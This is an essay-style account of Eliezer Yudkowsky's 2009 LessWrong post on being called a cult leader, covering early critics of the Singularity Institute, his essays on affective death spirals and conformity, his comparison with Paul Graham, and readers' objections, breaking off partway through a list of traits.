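# Yudkowsky's 2009 post "You're Calling *Who* A Cult Leader?" and the cult charge against the rationalists

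## The cult charge before March 2009 and Yudkowsky's first answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, posted the short essay "You're Calling *Who* A Cult Leader?" on the web forum LessWrong on 22 March 2009. It is about the charge, which people had been making for some time, that he led a cult. He had already written at length about cults and the fear of them. Critics had made several different complaints about him and his organisation, only some of which concerned cults.

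Yudkowsky was twenty-nine and had never attended college. He had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, a nonprofit that worked on the safety of advanced AI and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. The "singularity" is a predicted point at which machines smarter than people start to improve themselves and human forecasts are no longer much use. People who wanted to bring it about safely called themselves Singularitarians.

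Their early meeting place was SL4 (short for "Shock Level 4"), a mailing list whose first message went out in February 2000, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. As one member remembers it in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, Yudkowsky thought most people could not reason coherently about technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they knew, and he split the list off from an older one, Extropians, to discuss the most shocking ideas.

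In November 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson became the main contributors to Overcoming Bias, a new group blog on human rationality. Yudkowsky's essays there make up most of what readers now call the Sequences, and in February 2009 he used them to seed LessWrong. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, the reasoning he met on SL4 had exasperated him and he had made less progress on AI safety than he wanted, so he turned to teaching people how to think, partly to find and train future AI safety researchers. Readers who came for the essays on probability could therefore easily come across the cause of AI safety and a nonprofit that wanted money and volunteers for it.

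### The early critics

The first of these critics did not use the word "cult". Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, posted his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) to SL4 and another mailing list. ("SIAI" is the Singularity Institute, and "Friendly AI" was its term for AI that stays benevolent towards people.) Much of the critique is technical. Hibbard argued that the guidelines relied on words like "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, so a rich organisation could define them to suit itself. He also argued that only an already superintelligent machine could apply the institute's definition of friendliness, and that the guidelines gave the machine no clear values to learn by before then. He thought Bayesian reasoning, the updating of probabilities on evidence, was too limited a model of intelligence because it left out sensory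 experience and learning from reward.

Hibbard's first objection, though, was political. The institute expected any AI regulations from Congress to be unworkable, and trusted that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to get safety right. Hibbard answered that corporations and governments would own the most powerful machines and build their own aims into them, unless a public movement forced regulation on them. After the argument on the lists, he added that the institute showed a "contempt for the democratic process" that reminded him of debating Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. He warned that movements which claim to serve humanity while despising ordinary people cause misery once they get power.

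Two years later, in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), Hibbard turned to Yudkowsky's newer proposal, under which an AI would work out what humanity as a whole would want and act on that. He granted that it was an improvement but doubted that the calculation would ever converge on one answer. He also read the institute's advice to stay out of politics as implying that the only way to get safe AI was for the institute to build it first. He did not think it could, since Google, IBM and the US Department of Defense had far more money, and he thought the government would take over any small group that succeeded.

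Nearly all of this criticism is about whether the institute's ideas were right. The exception is the charge of contempt, which is about the attitude of its people, and Hibbard linked to the messages he meant so that readers could judge. Neither critique contains anything about how members treated one another. Hibbard also records that the institute replied to him and asked him to draft an enforceable regulation. That is slight evidence against the picture of a group closed to outsiders, since it is only one exchange with one critic.

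Dale Carrico, a teacher of literature and theory who wrote the blog Amor Mundi, introduced the vocabulary of cults. In posts at the end of October 2007, he described the Singularity Institute as "something like Robot Cult Ground Zero". In *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?* (2007), he called Yudkowsky a "would-be Singularitarian guru" and an authoritarian high priest awaiting the Robot God. By August 2009, in *Achievement of Superlative Futurology* (2009), he was calling the believers "Robot Cultists".

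Along with the insults, Carrico argued that transhumanists, who hope to use technology to extend human life and abilities far past their present limits, had taken over the attributes of God and given them technical names. Omniscience became superintelligence, omnipotence became hugely extended powers and lifespans, and perfect benevolence became superabundance. He thought this language stirred up religious passions where the public needed calm deliberation, and that talk of an urgent race to build the good machine before somebody built the bad one gave a small elite an excuse to bypass democracy. He said he did not claim to be certain that the feared scenarios would never happen, but he thought people working on present problems, such as malicious software and automated weapons, would deal better with whatever risk was real.

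Some of what Carrico wrote does concern group behaviour. He mocked the institute for "passing the collection plate" based on a 5% risk it could not justify, and he listed believers' names for outsiders ("Luddites", "Deathists"). He also quoted the physicist Richard Jones, who attributed the transhumanists' attachment to one speculative form of nanotechnology to "group-think and wishful thinking". Somebody could check these claims about talk, fundraising and tribal feeling by watching the group. But in these posts Carrico did not accuse anyone of isolating, exhausting or threatening recruits, which is what most people fear when they hear the word "cult".

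Not all of his allies liked the label. A few years later a writer at The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society, quoted one of Carrico's attacks on transhumanism and called it "pretty much spot-on", but thought it unwise of him to keep saying "Robot Cultists". The writer said that transhumanists cared more about improving the human body than about robots, that the cult comparison was "not entirely wrong, but mostly", and that repeating it made Carrico sound as insular as the people he was attacking. A commenter disputed the point about robots, saying that so many transhumanists were counting on a superhuman AI to deliver everything else. Nobody in the thread argued much for the cult comparison.

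Scholars of religion had meanwhile drawn a similar comparison more calmly. Robert Geraci's *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) found that popular books on robotics and AI contain the main elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of humans so that they can live there in purified bodies. His later paper *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* argued that belief in uploading minds into machines results from apocalyptic ideas that pervade Western culture. Amarnath Amarasingam's *Transcending Technology* (2008) classed futurology as a new religious movement, with charismatic leaders, authoritative texts and notions of salvation.

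Amarasingam said outright that he was not trying to refute the futurologists, and tracing where a belief came from does not settle whether it is true. A resemblance to the Book of Revelation is also not evidence of how a nonprofit in California treats its volunteers. Amarasingam's discussion of charismatic leaders comes closest to the cult charge, but he was writing about futurology in general. Outsiders also did not always know who followed whom. A journalist who interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008 took him for a disciple of Ray Kurzweil, the best-known proponent of the singularity. He later admitted the mistake in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, where he wrote that Yudkowsky was "no one's follower".

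### Why any cause drifts towards cultishness

Yudkowsky first answered the charge at length in December 2007, in a series of essays on Overcoming Bias. He named none of these critics in the essays most relevant here. Carrico had mentioned recent exchanges with Yudkowsky only weeks before, so Yudkowsky may have been responding to him. But he kept addressing a friendlier person, a newcomer who finds the ideas interesting and asks, a little anxiously, whether this is a cult.

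He began with the halo effect, the tendency to credit someone who has one good quality with others, as when an attractive person seems more honest. In *Affective Death Spirals* (2007), Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear chain reaction. Usually the reaction dies out, since seeming honest may make the person seem only a bit more attractive. When people feel strongly enough about a leader or a great idea, however, they look for new things to explain by it. Each explanation feels like confirmation, which strengthens the feeling and leads them to look for more. His example is a believing Communist who sees the wisdom of Marx in every hamburger sold at McDonald's.

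According to LessWrong's entry on the term, the spiral runs away when each nice thing said about the subject leads, on average, to more than one further nice thing. If that average is *k*, one compliment grows into 1 + *k* + *k*² + … compliments in total. The sum is 2 if *k* is 0.5, but it grows without limit if *k* is 1 or more. Yudkowsky offered the physics as a metaphor and did not measure *k* for any group, so the model explains how admiration could run away but doesn't show that it has in a given case.

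Ten days later he extended the idea from beliefs to groups. *Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult* (2007) opens with a press allegation, which he had not investigated, that senior Wikipedia administrators had become obsessed with banning critics. He wrote that looking for a hidden flaw in the project of collecting the world's knowledge would be a mistake, because ordinary people in an ordinary group will divide the world into insiders and outsiders, for a noble cause as readily as for a silly one. He called this state an attractor, a condition that a system slides into unless something keeps pushing it out, just as a house in summer heats up unless the air conditioner keeps running. *Death Spirals and the Cult Attractor*, LessWrong's introduction to these essays, describes the state as roughly an affective death spiral plus peer pressure and the casting out of dissenters, often with defensiveness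 about something members believe is perfect.

On this view cultishness comes in degrees, and the useful question is how much of it a group has and where. Yudkowsky applied this question even to science, asking whether journals favour famous authors and how well blind review works. He also applied it to people who praise reason, writing that calling the great idea "rationality" protects a group from cultishness about as well as a sign saying "Cold!" cools a house. This was awkward to publish when he was about to open a forum on rationality, and it is to his credit that he did.

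### The answer to the nervous newcomer

He applied these ideas to the cult question in *Cultish Countercultishness* (30 December 2007). He starts by granting that real cults are dreadful. They recruit people in a personal crisis by smothering them with affection, deprive them of sleep, move them to remote communes, take their savings and starve the disobedient. He says he ought to sympathise with anyone who fears ending up in one, but the question still grates on him, and he spends the rest of the essay trying to explain why.

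His first reason is that "cult", unlike "dog" or "cat", does not name a natural kind. Once you know that Socrates is human, you can infer without testing that hemlock will kill him, because human traits come as a package. Cult traits don't, so if a group adores its favourite idea and distrusts outsiders, you can't deduce that it will also deprive you of sleep or that the idea is false. Arguing from checklists is therefore futile, because the accuser finds an item that fits, the defender finds one that doesn't, and each claims to have won. Several of the usual items, such as "hierarchical authoritative structure", would also fit a corporation or a political party. Yudkowsky wants people to look at each trait separately and to judge an idea apart from its followers, since the nonsense New Agers talk about quantum physics is not evidence against quantum physics.

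This is a strong reply to Carrico and the scholars of religion where anyone used their parallels to dismiss the forecasts, but it doesn't apply to Hibbard, who had argued about the ideas all along.

The next problem is that the newcomer wants reassurance. Somebody who wants to hear "no" will read that cults use sleep deprivation, notice that their own group lets everyone sleep, and relax. But if every cause drifts towards the attractor, relaxing is a mistake. A member who has decided that the group is not a cult stops watching for the ordinary failings of any group, and may even refuse to see them, because admitting one would reopen the frightening question.

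Yudkowsky suspects that people who call cryonics a cult out of worry fear "lonely dissent", or being the only one in the room who believes something odd. Cryonics means freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. He says these people don't worry in the same tone about a party rally, where the loyalties and the bad reasoning are at least as strong. He adds that cryonicists, like libertarians, have no reputation for depriving converts of sleep.

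Here he draws on the conformity experiments that the psychologist Solomon Asch ran in the 1950s. Asch seated a subject among six to eight people who secretly worked for him, and had everyone say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The subject answered next to last. On the critical trials, all the others gave the same plainly wrong answer. Subjects gave that answer too 36.8% of the time, according to *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023). Yudkowsky had discussed the experiment four days before, in *Asch's Conformity Experiment* (2007), and reported that three quarters of the subjects conformed at least once and a third conformed more than half the time.

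Yudkowsky thought that variations on the experiment counted against the view that subjects were reasonably treating other people's eyesight as evidence. Conformity rises as the majority grows to three people but hardly increases as it grows to ten or fifteen, although fifteen witnesses should count for more than three. A single dissenter reduces conformity to between 5% and 10% of subjects, even when the dissenter gives a different wrong answer, so subjects seem to be relieved at having company more than they are weighing evidence.

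Asch's basic result has held up. When Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment in Bern, with 210 subjects and five confederates in each group, they found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid for correct answers. With political statements in place of lines, 38% of answers conformed. But *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a recent critique of how social psychologists tell such stories, notes that about 68% of the answers on Asch's critical trials were independent, and that a notable minority of subjects never gave in.

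The fear of standing alone is real, and it changes what many people say. Yudkowsky only suspected, and said so, that it also explains unease about cryonics or the Singularity Institute. Some of that unease may have a more ordinary explanation. Journalists, rivals and former members have had decades to expose what goes on inside a political party, but nobody has done that for a group of a few dozen people founded seven years ago, so a stranger might reasonably be warier of the small group. Yudkowsky partly concedes this when he says that it makes sense to ask for extra proof of weird claims, but he doesn't believe that the nervous person is doing anything so deliberate.

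His next step gives the essay its title. Cults hold their members by surrounding them with agreement, so that leaving would mean facing everyone's disapproval. A person ruled by fear of disapproval will stay out of odd groups but will struggle to leave one after joining. Cults also exploit the wish for a final, certain answer. Yudkowsky advises anyone who can't tell whether a group is a cult to decide under uncertainty, as people do about most things.

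Yudkowsky distinguishes caution from nervousness. He says he knows cautious people who can see that Singularitarianism is no full-blown cult but worry that it will become one, because believers could turn the idea of a powerful AI into something that agrees with every nice thing anyone says about it. He shares the worry and gives it as a reason he wrote the series. He says of his other cause that "giving people advice about how to think is an inherently dangerous business". In his terms, both causes are risk factors, as are strange beliefs and lofty goals generally. They make cultish behaviour more likely but are not harms in themselves. He can't say which of the two causes is riskier. He notices that people ask him the cult question far more often when he talks about AI than when he talks about probability theory, and he thinks that is because AI sounds weirder.

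Yudkowsky sees no legitimate reason, "full stop", for depriving people of sleep or threatening dissenters with a beating. Either practice is reason enough not to join a group, whatever anyone calls it. This is the most usable test in the essay, but it catches only the worst cases. A group that is never violent can still pressure its members for money or shun those who disagree. In these less extreme cases, he tells readers to look at how the group reasons and decide for themselves. That is sound advice, but it is hard to follow for a newcomer who has come to the group to learn how to reason.

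Yudkowsky saw that he was badly placed to answer the charge. A real "Evil Guru", he writes, would have an elaborate and plausible argument ready for why this is not a cult, and the nervous person would accept it gratefully. Any answer he gives therefore sounds like a defence, and he dislikes giving one. In a postscript he adds that the full explanation is too long to give everyone who asks, and that a listener who heard it all at once would probably take it as a confession. He writes a good deal about causes and frightened newcomers but very little about admiration for a leader, although Carrico had called him a guru by name. He addressed that part of the charge fifteen months later, when he compared his own case with that of the investor Paul Graham.

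## The argument of the 2009 post

Yudkowsky marked the post as a follow-up to two earlier essays, *Cultish Countercultishness* and *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate*. He had published the second two days before, on 20 March 2009. It begins with two appeals for money and asks why people who pride themselves on independent thinking are so bad at doing anything together.

The first fundraising appeal took place every year at the synagogue Yudkowsky had to attend as a boy. The rabbi and the treasurer explained the expenses, and members called out their pledges from their seats. Yudkowsky ran the second appeal in the early years of the Singularity Institute, which he left unnamed in the original but which a later edition names. He sent it to several mailing lists, whose readers were largely atheists, libertarians, programmers and science-fiction fans. Almost immediately, people began posting their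 reasons for not giving. Some questioned the institute's philosophy and mission. Others suggested places where it could find money, but none of them volunteered to ask.

Meanwhile, donations were arriving through PayPal. One donor sent $111.11, with a note about "one more hundred, one more ten" and so on down to one more penny. Other donors wrote that the appeal had finally got people to act. But none of them said anything on the lists. A donor who read the lists the next day found only arguments against giving, and could easily have thought no one else had donated.

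The SL4 archive has an October 2004 thread titled "SIAI: Donate Today and Tomorrow", which may or may not be about the same appeal. In it, Jeff Medina argues that Yudkowsky could fund his research by doing a PhD, since doctoral students get stipends, or could look for a university post without a doctorate. The advice was friendly and practical, and Medina was mainly correcting another member who thought the lack of a doctorate ruled out academia. Even so, someone who had just asked for donations might have found it exasperating.

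Yudkowsky tells the fundraising story from memory and gives no totals. The comparison is also a little unfair to the mailing lists. People at the synagogue pledged aloud because that was how the event worked, whereas many people post to a list only when they have something to add. Some donors on the lists may have kept quiet out of habit, not because they were embarrassed to agree. Their silence would still have had the same effect on other donors, which is what he cares about most.

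On Yudkowsky's mailing lists, supporters kept quiet, so everyone saw a unanimous crowd of objectors. He compares this with a cult, where doubters keep quiet and everyone grows more confident because the group looks unanimous, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. He concludes that groups that tolerate no disagreement and groups that tolerate only disagreement are both irrational, because each is willing to hear only some of its members' honest thoughts. He asks readers to imagine a conference where the first person at the microphone says "I agree with everything you said in your talk" and sits down, and the next person does much the same. He expects readers would flee the room in horror, although a queue of people criticizing the slides would seem normal to them.

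As a result, he thinks, such groups can't organise. Someone he knew complained that the Raëlians, a flying-saucer religion, had tens of thousands of members while his own rationalist cause could not get a thousand people to work on it. Yudkowsky would train rationalists in agreement as well as dissent, perhaps by having them wear a uniform one day or applaud everything a speaker says, and he admits that this sounds like "an evil cult". He also thinks the synagogue handled objections about right, since members raised them before or after the appeal. This arrangement restricts critics more than supporters, and it is uncomfortable to hear it recommended by the person who wants the money. If readers won't accept it, he asks at least that both sides speak up in public.

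The essay's second reason why these groups stay weak is that their members are ashamed of strong feelings. They confuse being rational with being dispassionate, or try to look sophisticated by caring less than other people. Yudkowsky replies that nothing in probability theory or decision theory forbids caring. Two days later he applied both complaints to people's feelings about a particular writer.

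### The comparison with Paul Graham

Yudkowsky opens the post by admitting that he used to be "a lot more worried" about being a cult leader before he started reading Hacker News, the technology forum run by Paul Graham's startup fund, Y Combinator. From time to time, someone on one of Yudkowsky's own mailing lists, chat channels or blogs would start talking about "cults", "echo chambers" and "coteries". This scared him, since he could not tell whether his readers agreed with him because he made sense or because he had "developed creepy mind-control powers". Asking them would not settle it, because they were nonconformists who would deny worshipping him whether they did or not.

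Yudkowsky could look at someone else in the same position, Paul Graham. Graham's essays appealed to much the same crowd, and his forum, Hacker News, had grown from about 1,600 visitors on a weekday at its launch in February 2007 to about 22,000 two years later. There Yudkowsky found people accusing Graham of leading a cult "in exactly the same tone".

Yudkowsky lists the differences between himself and Graham. Graham had written only a little about rationality, and more plainly than Yudkowsky did. He was independently wealthy and did not ask his readers for donations. He invested in young companies and had nothing to do with what Yudkowsky calls "mad-science-grade AI". He wanted to help a new generation of entrepreneurs and was not trying to save the world. Yudkowsky adds that he has never heard of Graham saying or doing anything that seemed cultish.

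Most of these differences are risk factors of the kind Yudkowsky had discussed in 2007, and they apply to him but not to Graham. If accusers were responding to those risk factors, they would not have accused Graham.

Yudkowsky then writes that some people compared the long hours founders worked at Y Combinator to the sleep deprivation that cults use. People also said that asking founders to move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where the startups are, was a cult tactic for separating them from friends and family. He says that this "outright broke my suspension of disbelief". He had named sleep deprivation and remote communes as marks of real cults, so he must have thought the comparison with Y Combinator failed, but he does not explain why. Presumably he thought it was obvious that founders choose their hours, and that it would be hard to isolate anybody in an industry hub full of other companies.

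Yudkowsky does not name the accuser. A commenter on LessWrong's 2013 rerun of the post reported that the web page calling Graham a cult leader had disappeared and that he could not find a cached copy.

Other people did call Graham a cult leader. In June 2009 the blogger Jason Kottke, in *Paul Graham profile*, quoted an *Inc.* magazine cover story in which someone called Y Combinator "more like a cult than a venture capital fund" and Graham its leader. The speaker said he did not mean it negatively. He made the comparison because Graham gave founders "a methodology and a value system" along with the money, which is a more sensible ground than the two that Yudkowsky chose to quote.

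Yudkowsky infers from this that the accusations have more to do with "the behavior of nonconformists in packs" than with whether anyone can make a plausible case for cultishness. He immediately adds that he does not understand parts of this behaviour, because he does not feel what these people feel.

### Praise, and a scene in a library

Yudkowsky offers an example of his own admiration. He calls *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book on logic, self-reference and the mind, "the most awesome book that I have ever read", and says it is terrible that so many people have died without reading it. He knows people who would never say or even think anything like that, because they would take such strong admiration as a sign that they had joined a cult, though he notes that Hofstadter does not have one. He is "pretty sure" that this discomfort with strong admiration explains the reaction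 to Graham's essays, and he begins to suspect that in his own case "not a single thing more is going on".

This is consistent with Yudkowsky's earlier warnings about affective death spirals. In *Resist the Happy Death Spiral*, an essay of December 2007, he recommended breaking a great idea into parts and thinking through how each is supposed to work. He advised against refusing to admire anything too much, and against hunting for an idea's faults until you feel unhappy about it again. So a person could admire a book without limit and still ask whether its third chapter was correct.

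He then claims that the most cultish-looking behaviour on Hacker News, "by far", comes from people showing off how willing they are to disagree with Graham. He invents a scene to explain how that feels to the person they are disagreeing with. You walk into a library and everyone stares. You go to the books on writing, and several people walk stiffly to other shelves while others watch you out of the corner of their eye. You take down *The Poem's Heartbeat*, a manual of poetic rhythm. Somebody at once announces that he is not reading that book, or anything about poetry, but *The Elements of Style*, which many mainstream writers recommend. Somebody else takes a second copy of *The Poem's Heartbeat* and assures you that he isn't reading it just because you are.

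A teenager nearby asks whether you are a writer and have any tips. You tell him to start writing now, because every writer has a million bad words to get through first, and you recommend a book on constructing scenes. He thanks you and takes it. The man with *The Elements of Style* is shocked that the boy would read a book "just because he told you to", and people gasp from several stacks away. The boy says "What?" when another bystander hurries to explain that he is of course capable of choosing for himself and must have rejected plenty of recommendations before.

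Everyone in the room except the teenager is choosing books with the writer in mind. The man who refuses the poetry manual and the man who takes it with an excuse both depend on the writer's choice as much as a disciple would. Everyone but the teenager is also obeying the same rule, that you must not be seen to follow. In Asch's experiment, a subject gave in to a majority about the length of a line. In this room, the majority puts pressure on people not to agree, and the boy resists it by taking some advice from a person who seems to know the subject.

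The scene is fictional, and Yudkowsky does not count or quote any real comments from Hacker News. He tells it from the point of view of the person everyone is watching. To that person, a reader who disagrees with Graham because Graham is wrong may look just like one who wants to be seen disagreeing.

His other example is that he had recently downvoted one of Graham's comments for the first time, after agreeing with someone who pointed out that it was wrong. He could not help thinking, "Gosh, I'm downvoting one of PG's comments." He thought this was silly, and blamed it on having read so many arguments about whether Hacker News was a cult, in which people defended their freedom to disagree with Graham. Once you start to wonder whether you are independent of someone, he says, it is hard to get your innocence back. This is a small piece of evidence that talk of cults can make people self-conscious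 about disagreeing even when they have a good reason to, but it is better evidence than the library example because it happened.

For the same reason, Yudkowsky declines to balance his praise of Hofstadter. He says there might be other things he admires as highly, and points where he disagrees with Hofstadter, but he won't list them because Hofstadter's book "doesn't need that kind of moderation". He adds that people have made awesome things and that it is okay to admire them highly.

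Yudkowsky considers whether others find such praise so hard because they are less confident. He may rate his own potential so highly that praising Hofstadter does not make him feel inferior, while they feel they are lowering themselves. He rejects this explanation because he strongly suspects he would praise the book just as freely if he were doing nothing interesting with his life. "There's some fear I don't feel, or some norm I haven't acquired," he writes, and he gives up guessing and asks his readers.

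Yudkowsky hopes to hear from someone who used to suppress the urge to praise and then had an epiphany, after which praise felt quite normal. The question is sincere but slanted, because he does not also ask to hear from people who once admired a writer freely and later changed their minds, and they might have known more about cults.

### From Graham's case to his own

Yudkowsky does not set his argument out formally, but it seems to go like this:

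1. People accuse both Graham and Yudkowsky of leading a cult, in the same tone.
2. Graham has done nothing cultish and lacks the risk factors that Yudkowsky has.
3. So neither cultish conduct nor those risk factors can explain the charge against Graham.
4. The best explanation is that nonconformists recoil from strong admiration.
5. Yudkowsky's readers and critics come from the same crowd.
6. So the same recoil explains the charge against Yudkowsky, and nothing else does.

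If Yudkowsky is right about Graham, the charge is sometimes baseless, and it is reasonable to think that whatever makes people accuse Graham also influences Yudkowsky's critics. But Graham's case doesn't support the last clause, "and nothing else does". It shows that people will make the charge when the risk factors are absent, not that the risk factors make no difference when they are present, and Yudkowsky has just listed several of his own.

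To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that nine in ten real cult leaders get called cult leaders, and that only one in ten other popular essayists do. If you thought there was a 5% chance that some essayist led a cult, hearing the charge should raise it to about 32%. Now suppose you learn from cases like Graham's that six in ten innocent essayists with nonconformist readers are called cult leaders too. The charge then raises your estimate only to about 7%. That makes it almost worthless as evidence, but it doesn't lower the 5% you started from. You might reasonably have started higher for a writer who asks for donations to save the world.

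Yudkowsky's answer also does not fully address the worry that opens the post, which is that he could not tell why his readers agreed with him. The comparison with Graham may explain why critics accuse him, but not why his admirers admire him. They could be in an affective death spiral even if every accuser were only showing off.

Yudkowsky's wording is more careful than the numbered version, since he only "begins to suspect" that nothing more is going on in his own case. The summary in the 2013 rerun leaves out this suspicion and his closing question to readers, and presents the whole thing as "a failure mode of the nonconformist community in general". Anyone who read only the summary would think his diagnosis was firmer than it was.

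### How to admire

In *On Things that are Awesome*, published on 24 March, he does much of what he had refused to do two days earlier. He names two more people he admires, the science-fiction novelist Greg Egan and E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who wrote on probability. He says that he disagrees with Hofstadter and Egan in many places and would correct Jaynes on quantum mechanics, but insists that he is not doing this to tone down his praise. He argues that knowing of many awesome things gives a person more to enjoy, and mentions in passing that having only one carries "certain mental health risks".

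In the most useful part of the post, Yudkowsky explains that his admiration is for particular works. When he thinks "Greg Egan", he means two novels, *Permutation City* and *Quarantine*, and by "Hofstadter" he means *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and, secondarily, a few essays. He finds it "scary as hell" that most people do their best work in a few particular years. He has no idea what any of these authors are like in their daily lives, and he thinks that expecting every word they utter to be as good as their best book is probably "some kind of failure mode".

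The halo effect can spread admiration from a book to its author and then to whatever the author says next. Admiring the particular book rather than the author is a better safeguard against this than anything in the cult post. A reader can admire the book as much as he likes without taking the author's word on anything else. Somebody could think the Sequences brilliant, for example, and still have no opinion about whether to give the Singularity Institute any money.

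He also answers Carl Shulman, a commenter on the cult post, who had suggested that people find it easier to admire those they aren't competing with. Yudkowsky says he instead feels awe most strongly when someone far outdoes him at something he has tried himself, as when a fantasy novel by Jacqueline Carey made his own unpublished fiction look grey. He is also more impressed by a work small enough to understand in detail than by something vast, and says he would sooner apply the word "sacred" to Hofstadter's book than to a mountain.

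Yudkowsky also applies the distinction between work and person to himself. He says that people who compliment "Eliezer Yudkowsky" are really complimenting his best writing. Those who met him were often shocked because they had imagined "way too much dignity". He began mentioning anime in his essays partly to correct that impression, and thought it had helped a bit. He knew Hofstadter, Jaynes and Egan only through their books, which makes it easy to separate the work from the person. His own readers, however, could argue with him every day on a forum he had founded, and some were giving money to his institute.

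## What readers objected, and what the word "cult" tracks

Yudkowsky had asked why strong praise made people uneasy, and hoped to hear from someone who had got over the feeling. "You're Calling *Who* A Cult Leader?" drew more than a hundred comments, many of them about whether to split charitable donations. One commenter, pjeby, said he had to get over a fear of being a "dupe" before he could learn about marketing. He thought that people who learn to despise a group avoid whatever its members do, so those who despise suckers avoid joining things. He had once avoided exercise for the same reason, because he didn't want to be like the vain people who enjoy it. The feeling went away when he re-examined his grudge against the group. He warned Yudkowsky that arguing wouldn't rid anyone of the feeling, because the attempt would feel like recruitment.

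Another reader admitted that they had already kept quiet on LessWrong, then only weeks old, when they wanted to speak up for Yudkowsky, because they expected people to call them a sycophant. Yudkowsky had complained of the same silence on his mailing lists.

Other readers were cautious because of bad experiences. Anne Corwin wrote that she had known people who seemed "sparkly" at first and turned out to want "puppy-dog supplicants (or worse)", so she was now careful around anyone with a fan club. She had changed her mind about Yudkowsky many times before deciding that he was no more sinister than any other middle-class American geek. She thought he confused people by not having gone to college and by discussing his own intelligence in public. Another reader, who admired Yudkowsky "very highly", had fallen into the "adore the guru" trap before and was afraid of doing it again. Yudkowsky had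 not asked to hear from such readers. He had begun to suspect that "not a single thing more" than a recoil from admiration was going on, which did not account for unease that came from experience.

Some of what Yudkowsky took for posturing may also have been ordinary communication. In LessWrong's 2013 rerun of the post, the commenter buybuydandavis agreed that it is always safer to criticise than to praise, but added that "I like him, except for a, b, c" may be the quickest way of telling people where you stand. Another commenter, jmmcd, didn't mind high praise but was put off by people echoing a writer's phrases or quoting him as an authority.

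### Status

Carl Shulman thought Yudkowsky could praise Hofstadter freely because they weren't rivals. He told Yudkowsky to imagine effusively praising Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who worked on the same dangers, as the last best hope for humane values. Yudkowsky granted the point about Bostrom but thought it showed something narrower, which he called role competition, where two people want the same position. He thought hardly any of the people who called Graham a cult leader could have wanted Graham's job, and he doubted that many LessWrong commenters wanted his own.

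Shulman replied that people can compete for status without planning to overthrow anyone, because they also try to narrow the gap between themselves and whoever is above them. You lose a little status by admitting inferiority to someone in your own circle and gain a little by successfully criticising that person. A reader called topynate added that the rivals were probably the other commenters. This suggestion fits the library scene better than Yudkowsky's explanation, since the man with *The Elements of Style* addresses the whole room.

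Paul Crowley, another commenter, gave an example from outside the rationalist community. Pavel Curtis ran LambdaMOO, a text-only online world that opened to testers in October 1990, according to *LambdaMOO*, a history of the project. Crowley remembered Curtis writing that newcomers, safely anonymous, were often exaggeratedly rude to his character to show that they would stand up to authority.

Curtis did report this, but only of "a significant minority". Most players who met his character for the first time were exaggeratedly polite. They called him "sir" and apologised for wasting his time, and many were afraid to contact him at all in case he punished them for it. He and the other administrators did have the power to delete players.

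Curtis wasn't trying to save the world or raise money, so his experience supports Yudkowsky's view that standing out in a community is enough to make some people show off their independence. But more people reacted the opposite way, by deferring to him, which Yudkowsky's post barely discusses. A forum owner who notices only the rude minority will underestimate how many people are deferring to him. And critics who are jealous of a leader can still find real faults.

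### Agreeing with one person about nearly everything

Scott Alexander, who later became a widely read blogger, felt some of the discomfort Yudkowsky had described. He felt that if all his opinions were "Eliezer-ish", he was relying too much on one person. He had read about half the books Yudkowsky recommended and had wondered whether that made him a follower, but decided he would stop reading them when the recommendations stopped being good.

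He also worried about how he would look from outside, and found this harder to dismiss. In most cases he knew of, a person who shared all of a charismatic leader's beliefs and kept praising the leader's insight was "a sheeple", and the leader had a cult. His examples were religion, political movements and Objectivism, the novelist Ayn Rand's philosophy. He agreed with Yudkowsky about nearly everything. He could tell himself that he had reached those views by independent reasoning, but he didn't trust that enough to disregard the other cases, presumably because Rand's followers would have told themselves the same.

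Anna Salamon asked Alexander what harm being a "sheeple" does, and how. He had quoted the proverb that if two people think alike, one of them isn't thinking. She replied that if two people disagree, at least one of them isn't thinking, citing the mathematician Robert Aumann's theorem that perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's opinions can't go on disagreeing. Alexander answered that he meant people whose judgment was clouded by affective death spirals.

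Salamon was right that agreement isn't a fault in itself, but the theorem doesn't help a reader tell whether he agrees because the arguments are good or because he has stopped checking them. One commenter tested this by working out the question from first principles whenever he thought Yudkowsky was wrong. This sometimes took him hours, and he usually ended up with Yudkowsky's answer. His test is better than introspection, but it leaves out every claim that never struck him as wrong.

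Another reader had a practical reason for keeping a distance. If a woman doubts global warming and also holds the standard conservative views on immigration and financial regulation, a listener can put her doubts down to her politics without supposing that she knows anything about the climate. Similarly, people who recognised this reader as a typical LessWrong member could discount the reader's views on freezing the dead. The reader thought this was rational and cultivated a "non-culty image" to avoid it. People who do this to protect their credibility look just like the characters in Yudkowsky's library, even if they aren't afraid of admiration.

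Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* is also a poor test of this worry, because readers can love it without adopting anybody's views on what to do with their money or careers. Another commenter explained the difference well, suggesting that people may be reluctant to take nearly their whole way of evaluating ideas from one man, with no independent source to vouch for him.

### What Graham and Yudkowsky had in common

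In the most detailed objection, Anatoly Vorobey argued that the accusers had noticed something real about Graham, and he compared Graham with two other people well known to programmers. Joel Spolsky wrote a famous blog and had an active discussion forum. Plenty of people respected him and plenty looked down on him, but nobody called him a cult leader. Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, had no forum, yet many people called him a cult leader.

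Vorobey suggested that people apply the label to someone who has some or all of these features:

- **One overriding cause.** Graham kept returning to startups, Stallman to free software, and Yudkowsky to the future of AI.
- **Power, real or imagined.** Graham decided who got into Y Combinator, Stallman controlled a major software project, and Yudkowsky was the most active writer on his site.
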